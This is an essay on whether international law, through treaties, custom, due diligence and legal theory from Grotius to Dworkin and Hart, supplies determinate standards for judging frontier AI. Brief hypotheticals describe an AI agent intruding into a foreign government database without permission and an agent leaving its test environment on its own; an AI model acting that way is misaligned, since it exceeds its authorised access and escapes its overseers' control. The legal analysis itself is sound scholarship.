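# Can international norms supply determinate standards for judging frontier AI conduct?

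## What it means to judge AI by international norms

International law is the set of norms that states accept as binding in their dealings with one another. It covers war, trade, the sea, diplomacy and human rights, and most of it predates the AI that people now want to judge by it. Frontier AI means the most capable current general-purpose AI models and the agents that use them. An agent is a program that uses such a model to pursue a task over many steps with little supervision.

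National law could in principle do all the judging. The trouble is that a model running in one country can do harm in another. Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, argued that it may even be impossible to link some AI systems to any one jurisdiction, and that states will therefore need some collective action. Until they take it, anyone who has to judge a case needs to know whether international law already contains a standard for it, and whether that standard is definite enough to use. A determinate standard, in the sense that matters here, is a norm that gives competent, independent interpreters the same verdict on most of the cases it covers. (The verdict need not be a wise one. A bad norm can be perfectly determinate.)

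### Models, developers and states

Suppose a company in one country develops and runs an AI agent, and the agent enters a government database in another country without permission. We can judge the model, the company and the company's home state separately. The judgment of the model concerns the intrusion itself. The judgment of the company concerns how it trained and tested the model, what access it granted and how closely it watched. The state's officials may have ordered the intrusion, known of it and done nothing, or never passed a law that would have made the company more careful. These judgments can differ, because a careful developer can release a model that misbehaves, and a state can meet all its obligations while a company on its territory does harm.

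Among a state, an AI company and its model, international law applies directly only to the state, although the rules of attribution determine whether the company's act counts as the state's own. A model has no legal personality, so it cannot sign a treaty, owe a legal duty or appear in court. "The model violated international law" is therefore shorthand for either "this would be unlawful if a state had done it" or "this puts some state or person in breach". The first meaning uses the norm as a standard for judging the model without applying the law to it. This can be sensible, since a developer may well want a model that refuses to help with a war crime.

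Individuals can be prosecuted for a short list of international crimes: genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression. These generally require proof of a guilty state of mind. Genocide, for instance, requires intent to destroy a group as such. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court for disputes between states, made this point about nuclear strikes in *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996). An engineer whose model causes an accident is far from having a guilty state of mind of this kind.

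Companies build most frontier AI, and international law mostly applies to them indirectly. The usual starting point is the 2011 UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which combine a state duty to protect people from abuses by business, a corporate responsibility to respect human rights, and access to remedy for victims. The state duty refers to obligations that states already have under binding law, but the corporate responsibility is an expectation, and a company that ignores it does not break international law merely by doing so.

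The first binding treaty on AI also works indirectly. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of European states, placed the duties in its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law (2024) on "each Party", meaning each state that joins, or the European Union. A party must apply the treaty to its own public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For all other private activity it must "address risks and impacts", but it chooses how. The Dutch Treaty Database's entry on the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* shows that these choices already differ. Norway declared that it will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private actors, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine promised "other appropriate measures". The same developer can therefore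 have different obligations in different places under a single article.

Chesterman would leave much of the everyday management of risk to industry standards, because they change faster than legislation. But he doubts that industry self-restraint will hold where the aim is to ban something outright, such as uncontainable AI, and he regards states as indispensable for such bans.

### Where international law comes from

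The standard list of sources of international law is Article 38 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice. Its wording dates back to 1920, when it formed part of the statute of the Court's predecessor (International Court of Justice, 2019). The article, reprinted in UC Law SF's *International Law Research Guide*, names treaties, custom and general principles of law as the primary sources. It lists judicial decisions and the writings of leading scholars only as "subsidiary means" for working out what the law is.

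Treaties bind the states that join them, but the AI convention shows that signatures alone do not bring a treaty into force. By late October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States and the United Kingdom but not China. The Dutch database recorded only one ratification, by the EU, which the Council of Europe (2026) dated to 15 May. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so the convention still needed four more ratifications, including all three from member states.

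Customary international law is unwritten. The UN General Assembly's *Identification of customary international law* (2018) sets out a method for identifying it, developed by the International Law Commission, the UN's expert body on international law. The method requires two elements. The first is a general practice, which must be widespread, representative and consistent among states. The second is *opinio juris*, which means that states follow the practice out of a sense of legal right or obligation. Governments everywhere roll out carpets for visiting presidents, but this isn't customary law because none of them thinks the law requires it. An investigator has to establish each element separately, but the practice doesn't have to have lasted for any minimum period.

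Several of the Commission's conclusions matter a good deal for AI:

- The conduct of companies is not practice that forms custom, although it may help in assessing what states do. If every leading developer adopted the same safety policy tomorrow, that would not make a customary rule.
- A national statute on AI does count as state practice, but a legislature that acts purely out of prudence supplies no *opinio juris*.
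- A resolution of an international organisation cannot create custom on its own. It can be evidence.
- A state that objects clearly and persistently while a rule is forming escapes it, peremptory norms aside. A state that is home to major developers could presumably use this exit.

It is hard to name any customary rule specific to AI, but general customary rules still apply to it. Custom requires self-defence to be necessary and proportionate, for example, and the International Court of Justice held in its advisory opinion on nuclear weapons that the UN Charter's rules on force apply whatever weapon a state uses. The same opinion shows how hard it is to get from general custom to a specific rule. States had refrained from using nuclear weapons for fifty years, and large majorities in the General Assembly had called every year for a convention to prohibit their use. The Court still found no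 customary ban, because states were deeply divided over whether this restraint reflected a legal obligation, and many continued to rely on deterrence.

According to the Peace Palace Library, general principles apply where neither treaty nor custom governs, and were meant to let courts adapt principles from national legal systems. Lawyers disagree about whether such principles can also arise within the international system itself. Bjorge, in *General Principles of Law Formed Within the International Legal System*, reports that the Commission's 2023 draft accepted this, but only very narrowly. There is no settled AI example, though one might emerge if most national systems came to hold developers liable for carelessly releasing a dangerous model.

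Soft law, which falls outside the list, consists of declarations, principles and codes that guide conduct without binding anyone. Many such documents cover AI, including the AI principles that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted in 2019. Governments can later turn such principles into statutes or use them to interpret a treaty.

### How clear is clear enough?

The international lawyer Thomas Franck, in *Fairness in International Law and Institutions*, defined determinacy as the ability of a text to convey a clear message. His main illustration is the continental shelf, the seabed over which a coastal state has rights. A 1958 treaty put the shelf's limit at a depth of 200 metres or, beyond that, as far out as the water's depth allowed the seabed's resources to be exploited. Better drilling equipment would therefore move the boundary, and in Franck's view the treaty in a sense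 set no rule at all. The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea instead defined the limit by distances, depths and the thickness of sedimentary rock. It is much harder to read but, Franck argued, far more determinate.

Franck granted that vagueness had the advantage of leaving room for new technology. Papić, in *In Defense of Uncertainty*, likewise argues that indeterminate rules of international law can serve values of their own. But vagueness also makes it easier for a state to explain away non-compliance. A norm requiring AI developers to do whatever is "technically feasible" would have the same advantage and defect as the 1958 text.

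Franck's best evidence that clear wording constrains states is Nicaragua's lawsuit against the United States in the 1980s. The United States had accepted the International Court's jurisdiction in 1946, except over "domestic" matters, and had reserved the power to decide which matters were domestic. When Nicaragua sued over, among other things, the mining of its harbours, American lawyers could have declared the matter domestic and, on Franck's account, ended the case. They made other arguments instead, and lost. Franck thought nobody wanted to stand up in court and call the mining of foreign harbours a domestic matter. This is one episode, and the lawyers may have had other reasons (Franck himself thought an implied condition of good faith limited the reservation), but it at least suggests that the plain meaning of "domestic" constrained them when nothing else did.

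In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart (1958) argued that every general word has a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of debatable cases around it. A rule that forbids vehicles in a public park plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates, a toy car or an aeroplane. Hart held that logic cannot settle such cases, so someone has to take responsibility for a decision. His opponent Lon Fuller doubted that even the core was so secure. As the legal theorist Frederick Schauer recounts in the *New York University Law Review*, Fuller asked about a group of patriots who want to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is far from obvious that the rule should keep it out.

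In Hart's terms, a norm may have a large, settled core, built up over a century of disputes between governments, and still be of little use for judging AI if most AI cases fall in the penumbra. A state that orders an AI agent to break into a foreign ministry is close to the core of existing law, but an agent that leaves a test environment on its own is not close to it.

Lawyers also distinguish rules from standards. A rule, such as a speed limit, fixes the answer in advance, while a standard, such as "drive with reasonable care", leaves it to be judged case by case. In Franck's example, a treaty can name the sum a state must pay for property it has taken, or it can promise "fair" compensation. (This report uses "standard" broadly, to cover both.) Rules tend to be more determinate, though "no vehicles in the park" is a rule with borderline cases, and decades of decisions can make "reasonable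 care" fairly predictable in ordinary traffic. Meier (2021), in *Indeterminacy of International Law?*, goes further, arguing that legal meaning comes entirely from practice, that is, from what judges, diplomats and practising lawyers do and believe. If that is right, careful drafting alone will not produce agreement about frontier AI, on which there is so far little legal practice.

### Four ways a norm can fail to guide

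Complaints that international law has nothing useful to offer on AI can mean quite different things.

- The norm may not be law, or not yet. The AI convention was in this position in October 2026, for want of ratifications.
- It may be valid yet vague. Nobody in the nuclear weapons case doubted that humanitarian law, the law governing how armed conflict is fought, was binding. The Court nonetheless could not decide whether a state might lawfully use nuclear weapons when its very survival was at stake, and it reached even that non-answer by seven votes to seven, with the President's casting vote. The seven opponents did not agree among themselves either. Three had also voted against the finding that no universal ban existed, while Vice-President Schwebel, in his dissenting opinion, thought that fifty years of state practice supported the legality of some uses. In the AI convention, the duty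 to ensure "adequate" transparency invites similar trouble.
- It may be clear yet inapplicable. The AI convention excludes national defence in one short sentence. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A military model falls outside, and so, often, will a model that a company is still developing.
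- It may be clear yet unenforceable. When Iranian militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, neither the Court nor the Security Council would even consider whether Iran's grievances excused it. Diplomatic immunity admitted no such argument. Iran held the hostages until January 1981 all the same.

A norm is indeterminate only if it is too vague to settle whether conduct meets it. The lack of a police force behind international law is a fair concern about compliance, but it does not show that the law is indeterminate. Franck observed in *Legitimacy in the International System* (1988) that most states follow the rules much of the time, even though the system has very little coercion behind it.

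### Discovered or made?

People who ask whether norms for AI are "discovered" or "made" are usually asking two questions at once, one of which is what law is. Positivists hold that law is whatever comes from recognised human sources, regardless of its moral merit. Natural lawyers hold that some law exists without being enacted and that people can discover it by reason. International law has a strongly positivist tradition. Franck quotes the *Lotus* judgment of 1927, in which the International Court's predecessor traced the rules binding on states to "their own free will". He also points out that the principle that states must keep their agreements cannot rest on agreement, because it would then have to bind states before it existed.

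The other question is whether judges may make law or only find it. Hart, though a positivist, rejected the idea that judges only find law. He traced that idea to the eighteenth-century jurist Blackstone, and an earlier positivist, John Austin, had called it a "childish fiction". On Hart's account, judges choose in the penumbra. But someone can believe that humans make all law without believing that judges make it. A court that searches state practice for a customary rule, for example, is trying to discover something that states have made.

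International judges mostly describe their work as discovering existing law. In the nuclear weapons case, some states told the International Court of Justice that answering the question would mean making law. The Court replied that its task was to identify existing principles, interpret them and apply them. Judge Schwebel, who dissented on the main holding, also warned against confusing the international law we have with the law we need. Meier cites similar earlier statements, including one from 1966 that the Court's duty is to apply the law as it is, not to make it. Article 38 of the Court's Statute lets it decide on fairness alone only if the parties agree. But Meier adds that most international lawyers now openly accept that judges exercise some discretion, though these lawyers disagree about how much.

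There are four main views on how international norms apply to frontier AI. The first is that the relevant norms already exist, in principles much older than the technology, and only need to be found and applied. The second is that no such norm exists until states agree on it or a legislature enacts it. The third, held by sceptics, of whom the Finnish jurist Martti Koskenniemi is the best known, is that competent legal argument can support either side of a dispute, whichever norm one starts from. The fourth is that general norms are enough, provided that courts, regulators and other institutions supply the missing detail.

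## The view that the norms already exist and are discovered

On this view, a court that applies an old principle to a frontier model makes no new law, because the principle covered the case before anyone had thought of it. The oldest version of this view is natural law. In *On the Law of War and Peace* (1625), the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius argued that some rules between nations follow from human nature, because people are rational and need one another's company. He thought these rules would keep some force even if there were no God. Grotius proposed two ways of finding them. One is to show that a rule fits this rational and social nature. The other is to observe that all nations, or all the "more civilised" ones, believe in the rule, and to infer that such a general belief probably has a general cause. He distinguished these rules from the law that nations had made by agreement.

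In *The Law of Nations* (1758), the Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel asked what a state owes its neighbours when its citizens harm them, which is now the main question about states and AI companies. He argued that a sovereign must not let citizens injure another nation or its people, but that it would be unjust to blame the nation for every wrong a citizen commits, because no government can watch everyone. Without relying on a treaty, Vattel came close to the modern duty of due diligence, which requires states to take reasonable steps to prevent harm but not to guarantee that none occurs.

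Vattel also held that because nations are free and equal, each judges for itself what natural law requires of it. Nations therefore had to treat a formally declared war as lawful on both sides in its effects, though at most one side could be in the right. So on his account, a norm could exist without nations reaching a common verdict under it.

### Dworkin: a right answer before any ruling

Few international lawyers would now argue from human nature alone. In *A New Philosophy for International Law*, the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (2013) wanted to return to a partly moral conception of international law, but one based on treaties, judgments and state practice. He began by attacking positivism, arguing that if law is only what recognised people have laid down, it must have gaps. Suppose a legal system has one rule for written defamation and another for spoken defamation, and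 someone videotapes a false statement at a political rally. If no official has said which rule applies, a positivist must conclude that there is no law on the point, and that the judge has to make some and apply it retrospectively. On the positivist view, almost any question about frontier AI would fall into such a gap.

Dworkin argued that international law cannot be founded on the consent of states, which international lawyers usually treat as its source, much as a legislature is the source of law in a national system. States are supposed to create custom by following a practice because they regard it as legally required, but they need a test for deciding what is legally required. A state cannot use its own belief that something is law as the test, and if it relies on what other states regard as law, those states need a test too. Dworkin concluded that some more basic principle, rather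 than consent, is the ground of the law.

The usual understanding of this sense of obligation, *opinio juris*, raises the same puzzle. ESIL's *Distinguishing the Legal Bindingness and Normative Content of Customary International Law* explains that lawyers most commonly treat *opinio juris* as a belief that the obligation already existed when states acted on it. But if the belief helps to create the obligation, the first states to hold it were mistaken. Someone who thinks norms are discovered can say those states were right, but must then explain where the obligation came from.

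Dworkin explained law as a distinct part of political morality, consisting of the rights and duties that people may demand that courts enforce without any further political decision. An American, for example, has a legal right to a benefit that Congress has already granted, and at most a moral right to a better one. Since no court has such power over all states, Dworkin imagined one with effective sanctions and asked what it could properly enforce. The first of the two principles he gave it is that states have a duty to reduce the dangers of a world of unrestrained sovereign states, including their failure to cooperate against economic, medical or environmental disaster. The second is that when many states, with a large share of the world's people, have settled on a code of practice, the others have at least a provisional duty to join it if that would make the international order more legitimate.

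The effect is clearest in interpretation. The UN Charter forbids force against the "territorial integrity or political independence" of any state. Suppose a government uses an AI agent to shut down another country's power grid. If consent is the basis of the law, we have to ask what the signatories understood those words to mean, and no government in 1945 had a view on AI agents. Dworkin would ask which purpose best justifies the rule and whether the attack defeats that purpose. That question can have an answer before any court or conference has addressed it.

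The imagined court is the weakest part of the theory. States sign treaties knowing that no such court exists, and some would not have signed if it did. It is odd to hold them to a reading that assumes the enforcement they were careful to avoid. The theory also depends on moral questions having objectively correct answers, as *Reexaminando a filosofia do direito internacional de Ronald Dworkin* (2017) acknowledges while defending the theory.

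A more practical problem for judging AI is that a right answer can exist without competent lawyers agreeing on what it is. Dworkin himself described law as a concept that people share while disagreeing, "sometimes dramatically", about how to apply it. So even if he was right about what law is, it would not follow that international law contains determinate standards for AI, because something else would have to lead interpreters to the same answer.

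### The climate opinion

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice advised the UN General Assembly on what states must do about greenhouse gas emissions. The United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025) discusses the climate treaties at length, but its section on customary international law is more useful for AI, because there the Court had to apply general law to a problem unlike those in its earlier cases.

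The duty to prevent harm across borders began with a short line of precedents. In *Trail Smelter* (1941), an arbitral tribunal held that no state may let fumes from its territory cause serious injury in another state. In *Corfu Channel* (1949), the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used against the rights of other states. In its 1996 nuclear weapons opinion, it recognised a general obligation to respect the environment of other states and of areas beyond national control. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay, the Court added that a state must use all the means at its disposal to avoid significant damage.

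Some participants objected that these cases were about direct harm across a border, whereas climate change is cumulative and global. The Court replied that the 1996 wording already covered global concerns, so the duty to prevent significant harm also applied to the climate. The Court described this as an existing obligation, although no earlier judgment had applied it to greenhouse gases.

The Court then had to decide how much care the duty demands. Due diligence normally depends on the particular state's circumstances, but the Court thought it could identify a general standard here because of the character of the risk, which it called "indisputably established". It relied on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, whose reports the participants accepted as the best available science. The more probable and serious the harm, the more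 a state must do to prevent it, so the Court concluded that the standard for the climate is "stringent".

It then set out some of what the standard requires. A state must have laws that regulate private as well as public operators, and it must monitor and enforce them. The state must also assess risks, notify and consult other states where appropriate, and use readily available technology. Richer and more capable states must do more. Non-binding technical norms can help show what diligence currently requires, so soft law can matter without becoming a treaty.

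The Court declined to apply at least one attractive principle, which counts against the suspicion that judges who "discover" law will discover whatever they like. Several participants had invoked the principle that the polluter pays. The Court left it out of the applicable law because it found the principle in none of the climate treaties and found no acceptance that it applies directly between states unless a treaty says so.

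The opinion was unanimous, only the fifth such advisory opinion in nearly 80 years, according to the American Society of International Law. That is some evidence that old norms can yield a common answer to a new problem, but it shouldn't be given too much weight, because the judges deliberated together and some appended separate opinions or declarations. They also found no particular state in breach, and judges can agree on a general duty much more easily than on who has violated it. The Court said that finding a breach would need a case-by-case assessment, with possibly complex questions about causation and how to divide responsibility.

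### From precaution to a duty to regulate AI

Just Security's *AI Governance in the Age of Uncertainty* similarly argues that international law is technology neutral, so general rules apply to AI whenever they are relevant to the behaviour in question, and lawyers can adapt them by "evolutionary interpretation". Governments that see no need for a new treaty on autonomous weapons say much the same about humanitarian law. The article says due diligence standards "may inform" what people expect of states and companies, which is a much weaker claim than that they already settle it. It also gives a tactical reason for starting with existing law: states negotiating an AI treaty might weaken their existing duties to reach a consensus.

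A much more ambitious argument comes from three law professors in Hong Kong. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have a duty to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. AI might cause human extinction. Experts disagree about how likely this is, but they generally accept that the risk is not zero.
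2. Under the precautionary principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The best-known version is in the Rio Declaration of 1992.
3. The principle is part of general international law and extends beyond the environment. Treaties on chemicals and biotechnology use it, as do world trade rules on health measures and EU health law.
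4. It can oblige states to act as well as permit them to. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that a state fails in its due diligence if it disregards plausible indications of risk.
5. The right to life, which binds states through treaties and custom, requires them to protect people against reasonably foreseeable threats. The threat can come from nature or from a private company, and the victims can be abroad.
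6. Protection requires a working system of law and administration. For dangerous activities, the European Court of Human Rights has required rules on licensing, operation, security and supervision.

It follows that states must regulate AI development to reduce the risk of extinction, whoever the developer is. Druzin and colleagues accept that this duty falls only on states.

The claim that precaution extends beyond the environment looks weakest. Druzin and colleagues themselves report that the exact meaning of precaution remains unclear, that at least one specialist confines it to the environment, and that a world trade panel in 2006 knew of no authoritative ruling that made it a general principle of law. The climate opinion helps them in one respect, since the Court agreed that precaution is part of due diligence. But the Court was discussing environmental harm, and it treated precaution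 as one of the principles that guide the interpretation of other rules, not as a free-standing duty.

Perhaps the argument could rest on the right to life instead of precaution. The precedents help, but less than they first appear to. In *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), the UN Human Rights Committee considered a threat from sea-level rise 10 to 15 years away, which shows that a threat need not be imminent. Yet the Committee found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to act. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), one of the European Court's decisions on dangerous activities, experts had reported the risk of a methane explosion at a rubbish tip to the authorities two years before one killed 39 people. Nobody can produce a comparable report on human extinction. When someone complains that the police failed to protect a particular person, the same court requires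 a "real and immediate" risk.

It is also unclear what the duty would demand. Druzin and colleagues would like states to keep AI products off the market until developers fully understand their possible harms. This reading of precaution would shift the burden of proof to developers, and Druzin and colleagues concede that it lacks sufficient international support. In *Pulp Mills*, the International Court declined to read such a shift into the treaty at issue. Without that shift, the argument implies that a state breaches the duty if it is home to frontier developers and has no relevant regulation or supervision at all. It does not clearly establish whether the duty requires, say, a licensing regime or only a law that makes developers publish their safety tests.

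Opponents reply that AI regulation sacrifices definite benefits to guard against a speculative harm. In response, Druzin and colleagues cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a critic of the precautionary principle who nevertheless accepts a large margin of safety against catastrophes to which no one can assign a probability. This seems a fair answer to the demand for a full cost-benefit analysis, but it doesn't resolve the problem that AI might also save lives. UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, has encouraged states to use AI to protect the right to life, so a government that delayed a medical model might have to justify the delay under the same right.

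Human rights might instead serve as a standard for the model itself. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, considered this in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020). Gabriel argued that because people disagree deeply about morality, the task is to find principles for AI that people with different beliefs can endorse without first settling which moral theory is true. Human rights are a candidate because they already have wide international support and people can justify them from within quite different traditions. Gabriel offered them as one possibility, alongside principles that people would choose without knowing their own place in society and methods for combining people's views by something like a vote.

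This supports the discovery view only in part, because the thing discovered is an agreement between people, which a positivist can also accept. Human rights also mostly set minimum protections against governments. A developer can infer from them that a model should not help to torture anyone, but they give little guidance on how it should answer a lonely user or how much risk it may take with someone else's files.

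### Does the Court find custom or merely assert it?

In its climate opinion, the International Court of Justice supported states' duty to prevent significant environmental harm by noting that participants generally agreed on it and by quoting earlier decisions, without surveying what states do. Talmon (2014), in *Determining Customary International Law*, found that this is common. The Court has hardly ever stated how it determines whether a customary rule exists and what it contains. Talmon distinguished induction, which infers a rule from the practice of states, from deduction, which derives it from another rule or principle. The Court uses both, but on Talmon's account it mainly asserts the rules. If so, judges may be making the law they are said to discover.

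The International Law Commission's commentary allows some deduction in identifying customary rules, although the Commission's two-element method seems to forbid it. Deduction may be used, with caution, where a possible rule operates against the background of a more general one that itself rests on practice. Under the commentary, the weight of a court's decision on custom also depends on the quality of its reasoning and on how states and later courts receive it. The climate opinion meets these tests reasonably well. The general duty to prevent harm rested on decades of decisions and had broad support among the participants, and applying it to the climate was a deduction of the kind the commentary permits.

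Michael Wood, who led the Commission's work on the subject, and his co-author Omri Sender reply to Talmon that assertion is not a method but a way of stating a familiar conclusion, according to CILJ, the Cambridge International Law Journal's site. Their argument works well for old rules, since no court needs to survey almost 200 governments to establish that ambassadors have immunity. It would not excuse a court that simply asserted a customary duty to regulate frontier AI, because that conclusion is not familiar.

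EJIL: Talk!'s *Induction, Assertion and the Limits of the Existing Methodologies* suggests that the Court may assert custom so often because the accepted methods are themselves limited. A follower of Dworkin wouldn't require a survey of state practice, but would require the Court to argue why the principle behind the old cases covers the new one. A bare assertion doesn't provide that argument either.

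### Who would play the IPCC's part?

Without the IPCC, the Court could still have said in its climate opinion that states must act with due diligence, but it would have had far less reason to call the standard stringent. AI has two possible counterparts to the IPCC. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and first published in full in January 2025, reviews research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. About 30 governments nominated advisers to it, but its writers control the content. The other is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created in August 2025. Its 40 experts are to produce yearly assessments without prescribing policy, and its mandate excludes military AI.

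Either the UN panel or the Safety Report could supply a court with evidence, but neither yet has the IPCC's authority. That authority comes partly from governments approving the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, so they can hardly dispute them in court later. The IPCC has also been reporting since 1990, while a report on frontier models can be out of date within months. The UN panel has the better claim to represent governments, and the Safety Report has the longer record, but neither can report a consensus where experts disagree. The first full Safety Report found that experts differ widely on how likely humans are to lose control of AI. Experts should agree more easily on narrower risks such as AI-assisted hacking, where there are incidents to count.

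The duty still applies despite this kind of disagreement, because the Court tied the amount of care to the strength of the evidence. In the text the United Nations published, due diligence becomes more demanding where generally recognised evidence shows that significant harm is highly probable. The extinction risk from AI does not meet that test. But a state also fails in its diligence if it disregards plausible indications of a risk, and it must actively seek the scientific information it needs to assess one. If these requirements carry over from the environment to AI, they set a low but real standard, under which a government that hosts frontier developers and makes no effort to find out what their models can do is in breach on almost any reading.

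A better scientific panel on AI would not necessarily make the norms more determinate. The IPCC described how the dangers grow between 1.5°C and 2°C of warming, but states made 1.5°C their main goal, through the Paris Agreement and later decisions. The International Court of Justice then used that figure to judge whether national climate plans are adequate. States have not agreed on a comparable figure for AI.

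## The view that norms are made by states and legislatures

On this view, if states have not agreed on a figure for AI, a court has none to discover, and a judge who announced one would be choosing it. The view has an international and a domestic version, which people often confuse, though a person can hold either without the other. The international version is that a state owes only what it has agreed to. The domestic version is that elected bodies should choose the rules and decide who may sue over them.

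### Consent and the *Lotus* case

In August 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* collided on the high seas with a Turkish collier, the *Boz-Kourt*, which sank, killing eight Turks. When the *Lotus* docked in Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested the French officer of the watch, and a Turkish court convicted him of manslaughter. The two governments took their dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice. France argued that Turkey had to point to a rule allowing the trial, while Turkey argued that it could hold the trial unless France pointed to a rule forbidding it.

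In 1927 the Court sided with Turkey on the President's casting vote, after the judges split six to six. It reasoned that the rules binding on states come from their own free will, so nobody may presume a restriction on their independence. France had pointed out that states rarely prosecuted foreign officers over collisions. The Court answered that this would show a custom only if those states had refrained because they felt obliged to.

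By this reasoning, a state that hosts a frontier developer may let it train whatever model it likes unless a critic can name a treaty or custom that forbids it. The usual justification is that states have no common government, so none of them has the authority to impose a rule on another. Relying on consent also has a practical advantage, at least when states consent by treaty, because anyone can look up the treaty's text, date and parties.

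The aftermath of the *Lotus* judgment fits the theory rather well. Shipping nations disliked the result, and in the 1958 Convention on the High Seas they agreed that only the ship's flag state or the officer's own state may prosecute after a collision. They changed the rule by agreement, without having to argue that the Court had misread some deeper principle.

The theory's weak point is that it treats the law's silence as permission. In 2010 the International Court of Justice advised that Kosovo's declaration of independence had not violated international law, because no rule prohibited it. Judge Bruno Simma objected that this repeated the *Lotus* approach, and that international law might instead be deliberately silent on a matter, or merely tolerate it. The objection seems stronger still for frontier AI, because governments that had never heard of such models did not decide to permit them.

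### Positivism without consent

A positivist doesn't have to believe that international law binds states only by their consent, and Hart did not. In *The Concept of Law* (1961) he pointed out that a new state, such as Iraq in 1932 or Israel in 1948, is at once subject to general international law without being asked to agree. Likewise, a landlocked state that acquires a coast also acquires the duties of a maritime power. A country whose first frontier AI company has just started up looks much like that landlocked state. Any general duties of states that host dangerous activities apply to it from that day.

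For Hart, a rule of international law exists if states in practice accept it and use it to criticise one another. So a positivist can accept the customary duty to prevent harm across borders. But a positivist will resist the claim that this duty already includes, say, a testing requirement for AI models that no treaty, state practice or court decision has established.

Hart also had a moral reason for separating law as it is from law as it should be. His 1958 essay discussed a German woman who, in 1944, got rid of her husband by reporting his insults about Hitler to the authorities. After the war a court punished her. On the account Hart had read, the court held that the Nazi statute she relied on had never been valid law because it offended conscience. Hart would have preferred an openly retroactive statute. He thought it was an evil to punish someone for what was legal at the time, but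 such a statute would at least have been open about choosing to do so. If an AI developer released a model that caused a catastrophe, and no law had forbidden the release, a follower of Hart would rather see a legislature pass an openly retroactive law than a court declare that the release had been illegal all along.

The best-known attack on the idea that judges discover law came from Oliver Wendell Holmes, a justice of the US Supreme Court. In *Southern Pacific Co. v. Jensen* (1917), the majority relied on general maritime law to deny New York workers' compensation to the family of a man who had died unloading a ship. Holmes, dissenting, wrote that the common law is not "a brooding omnipresence in the sky" but the voice of some identifiable sovereign. He dissented again in 1928, in a dispute between two taxi companies. One had moved its incorporation from Kentucky to Tennessee so that it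 could sue in federal court, where judges applied their own "general" common law and upheld its monopoly at a railway station. Kentucky's courts would not have enforced the monopoly. If both sets of judges were discovering the same law, it is hard to see why the outcome depended on which court heard the case. The Supreme Court adopted Holmes's position in *Erie Railroad v. Tompkins* (1938).

Holmes's objection does not rule out customary international law, because a lawyer can identify the states whose practice makes it. The objection is stronger against Dworkin's imagined world court, which no sovereign has set up.

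The remaining argument is democratic: legislators should set the norms because they answer to voters. Any rule about how much testing a company must do before releasing a model trades some people's interests against others', since more testing costs money and delays useful products, and less testing exposes strangers to harm. Legislators can hold hearings, change the rule if it turns out badly, and lose their seats over it, whereas a judge of the International Court of Justice sits for nine years and faces no electorate. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, made a similar point about companies, calling for "elected governments serving the public" to shape the future of AI.

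The argument is somewhat weaker between states. Many governments that sign treaties are unelected. A Kenyan harmed by an American model cannot vote in the United States, and her own government has no frontier developer to regulate. But the argument still counts against letting developers choose the standard for themselves, since even fewer of the people affected can remove them.

### From torture in Paraguay to *Sosa*

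The domestic version was tested most fully in a dispute over one sentence of the Alien Tort Statute, an American law from 1789. The statute lets US federal courts hear a foreigner's civil claim for a wrong "committed in violation of the law of nations" or of a US treaty. As the U.S. Supreme Court recounts in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026), attacks on foreign diplomats, including an assault on the secretary of the French legation in Philadelphia, had embarrassed Congress before the statute passed. Hardly anyone then used the statute for almost 200 years.

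In *Filartiga v. Pena-Irala* (1980), a Paraguayan father and daughter sued a Paraguayan police officer in New York for torturing the father's son to death. Congress had never passed a law that gave them a right to sue, but the appeals court let the case go ahead, holding that the statute opened federal courts to claims over rights that international law already recognised. This is the discovery view in practice. The court found a norm against torture that already existed, and this gave the victim's family a remedy. Foreign victims of other abuses soon sued too.

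The Supreme Court first interpreted the statute in *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004). Humberto Alvarez-Machain was a Mexican doctor whom US drug agents had paid other Mexicans to abduct and bring over the border, and he sued one of the abductors for arbitrary detention. The Court noted that lawyers in 1789 thought of judges as finding the common law, of which the law of nations was part. By 2004 most lawyers thought that judges made it. The Court therefore held that the statute gave courts jurisdiction but created no right to sue. It nonetheless left judges a narrow power to create such rights, in two steps:

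1. The plaintiff must identify a norm with "definite content and acceptance among civilized nations", comparable to the offences that Congress would have had in mind in 1789. Blackstone had named three of these: violating a safe conduct, infringing the rights of ambassadors, and piracy.
2. The court must then decide whether creating a right to sue would be prudent, given the possible effects on foreign policy and the fact that Congress has not acted.

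The first step is about the closest any court has come to a legal test for a determinate standard, and Alvarez-Machain's claim failed it. He had been held illegally for less than a day. The Court thought his version of the norm would let people sue in America over any arrest in the world that local law did not authorise.

The test seems to have filtered out some cases. In her dissent in the 2026 case, Justice Sonia Sotomayor cites a count by Ewell, Hathaway and Nohle (2022) of 300 suits under the statute, of which 52 succeeded. Courts threw out over a third of the other 248 because the plaintiffs had not identified a suitable norm. This shows that judges took the requirement seriously, but it does not show that two judges would have agreed on the same case.

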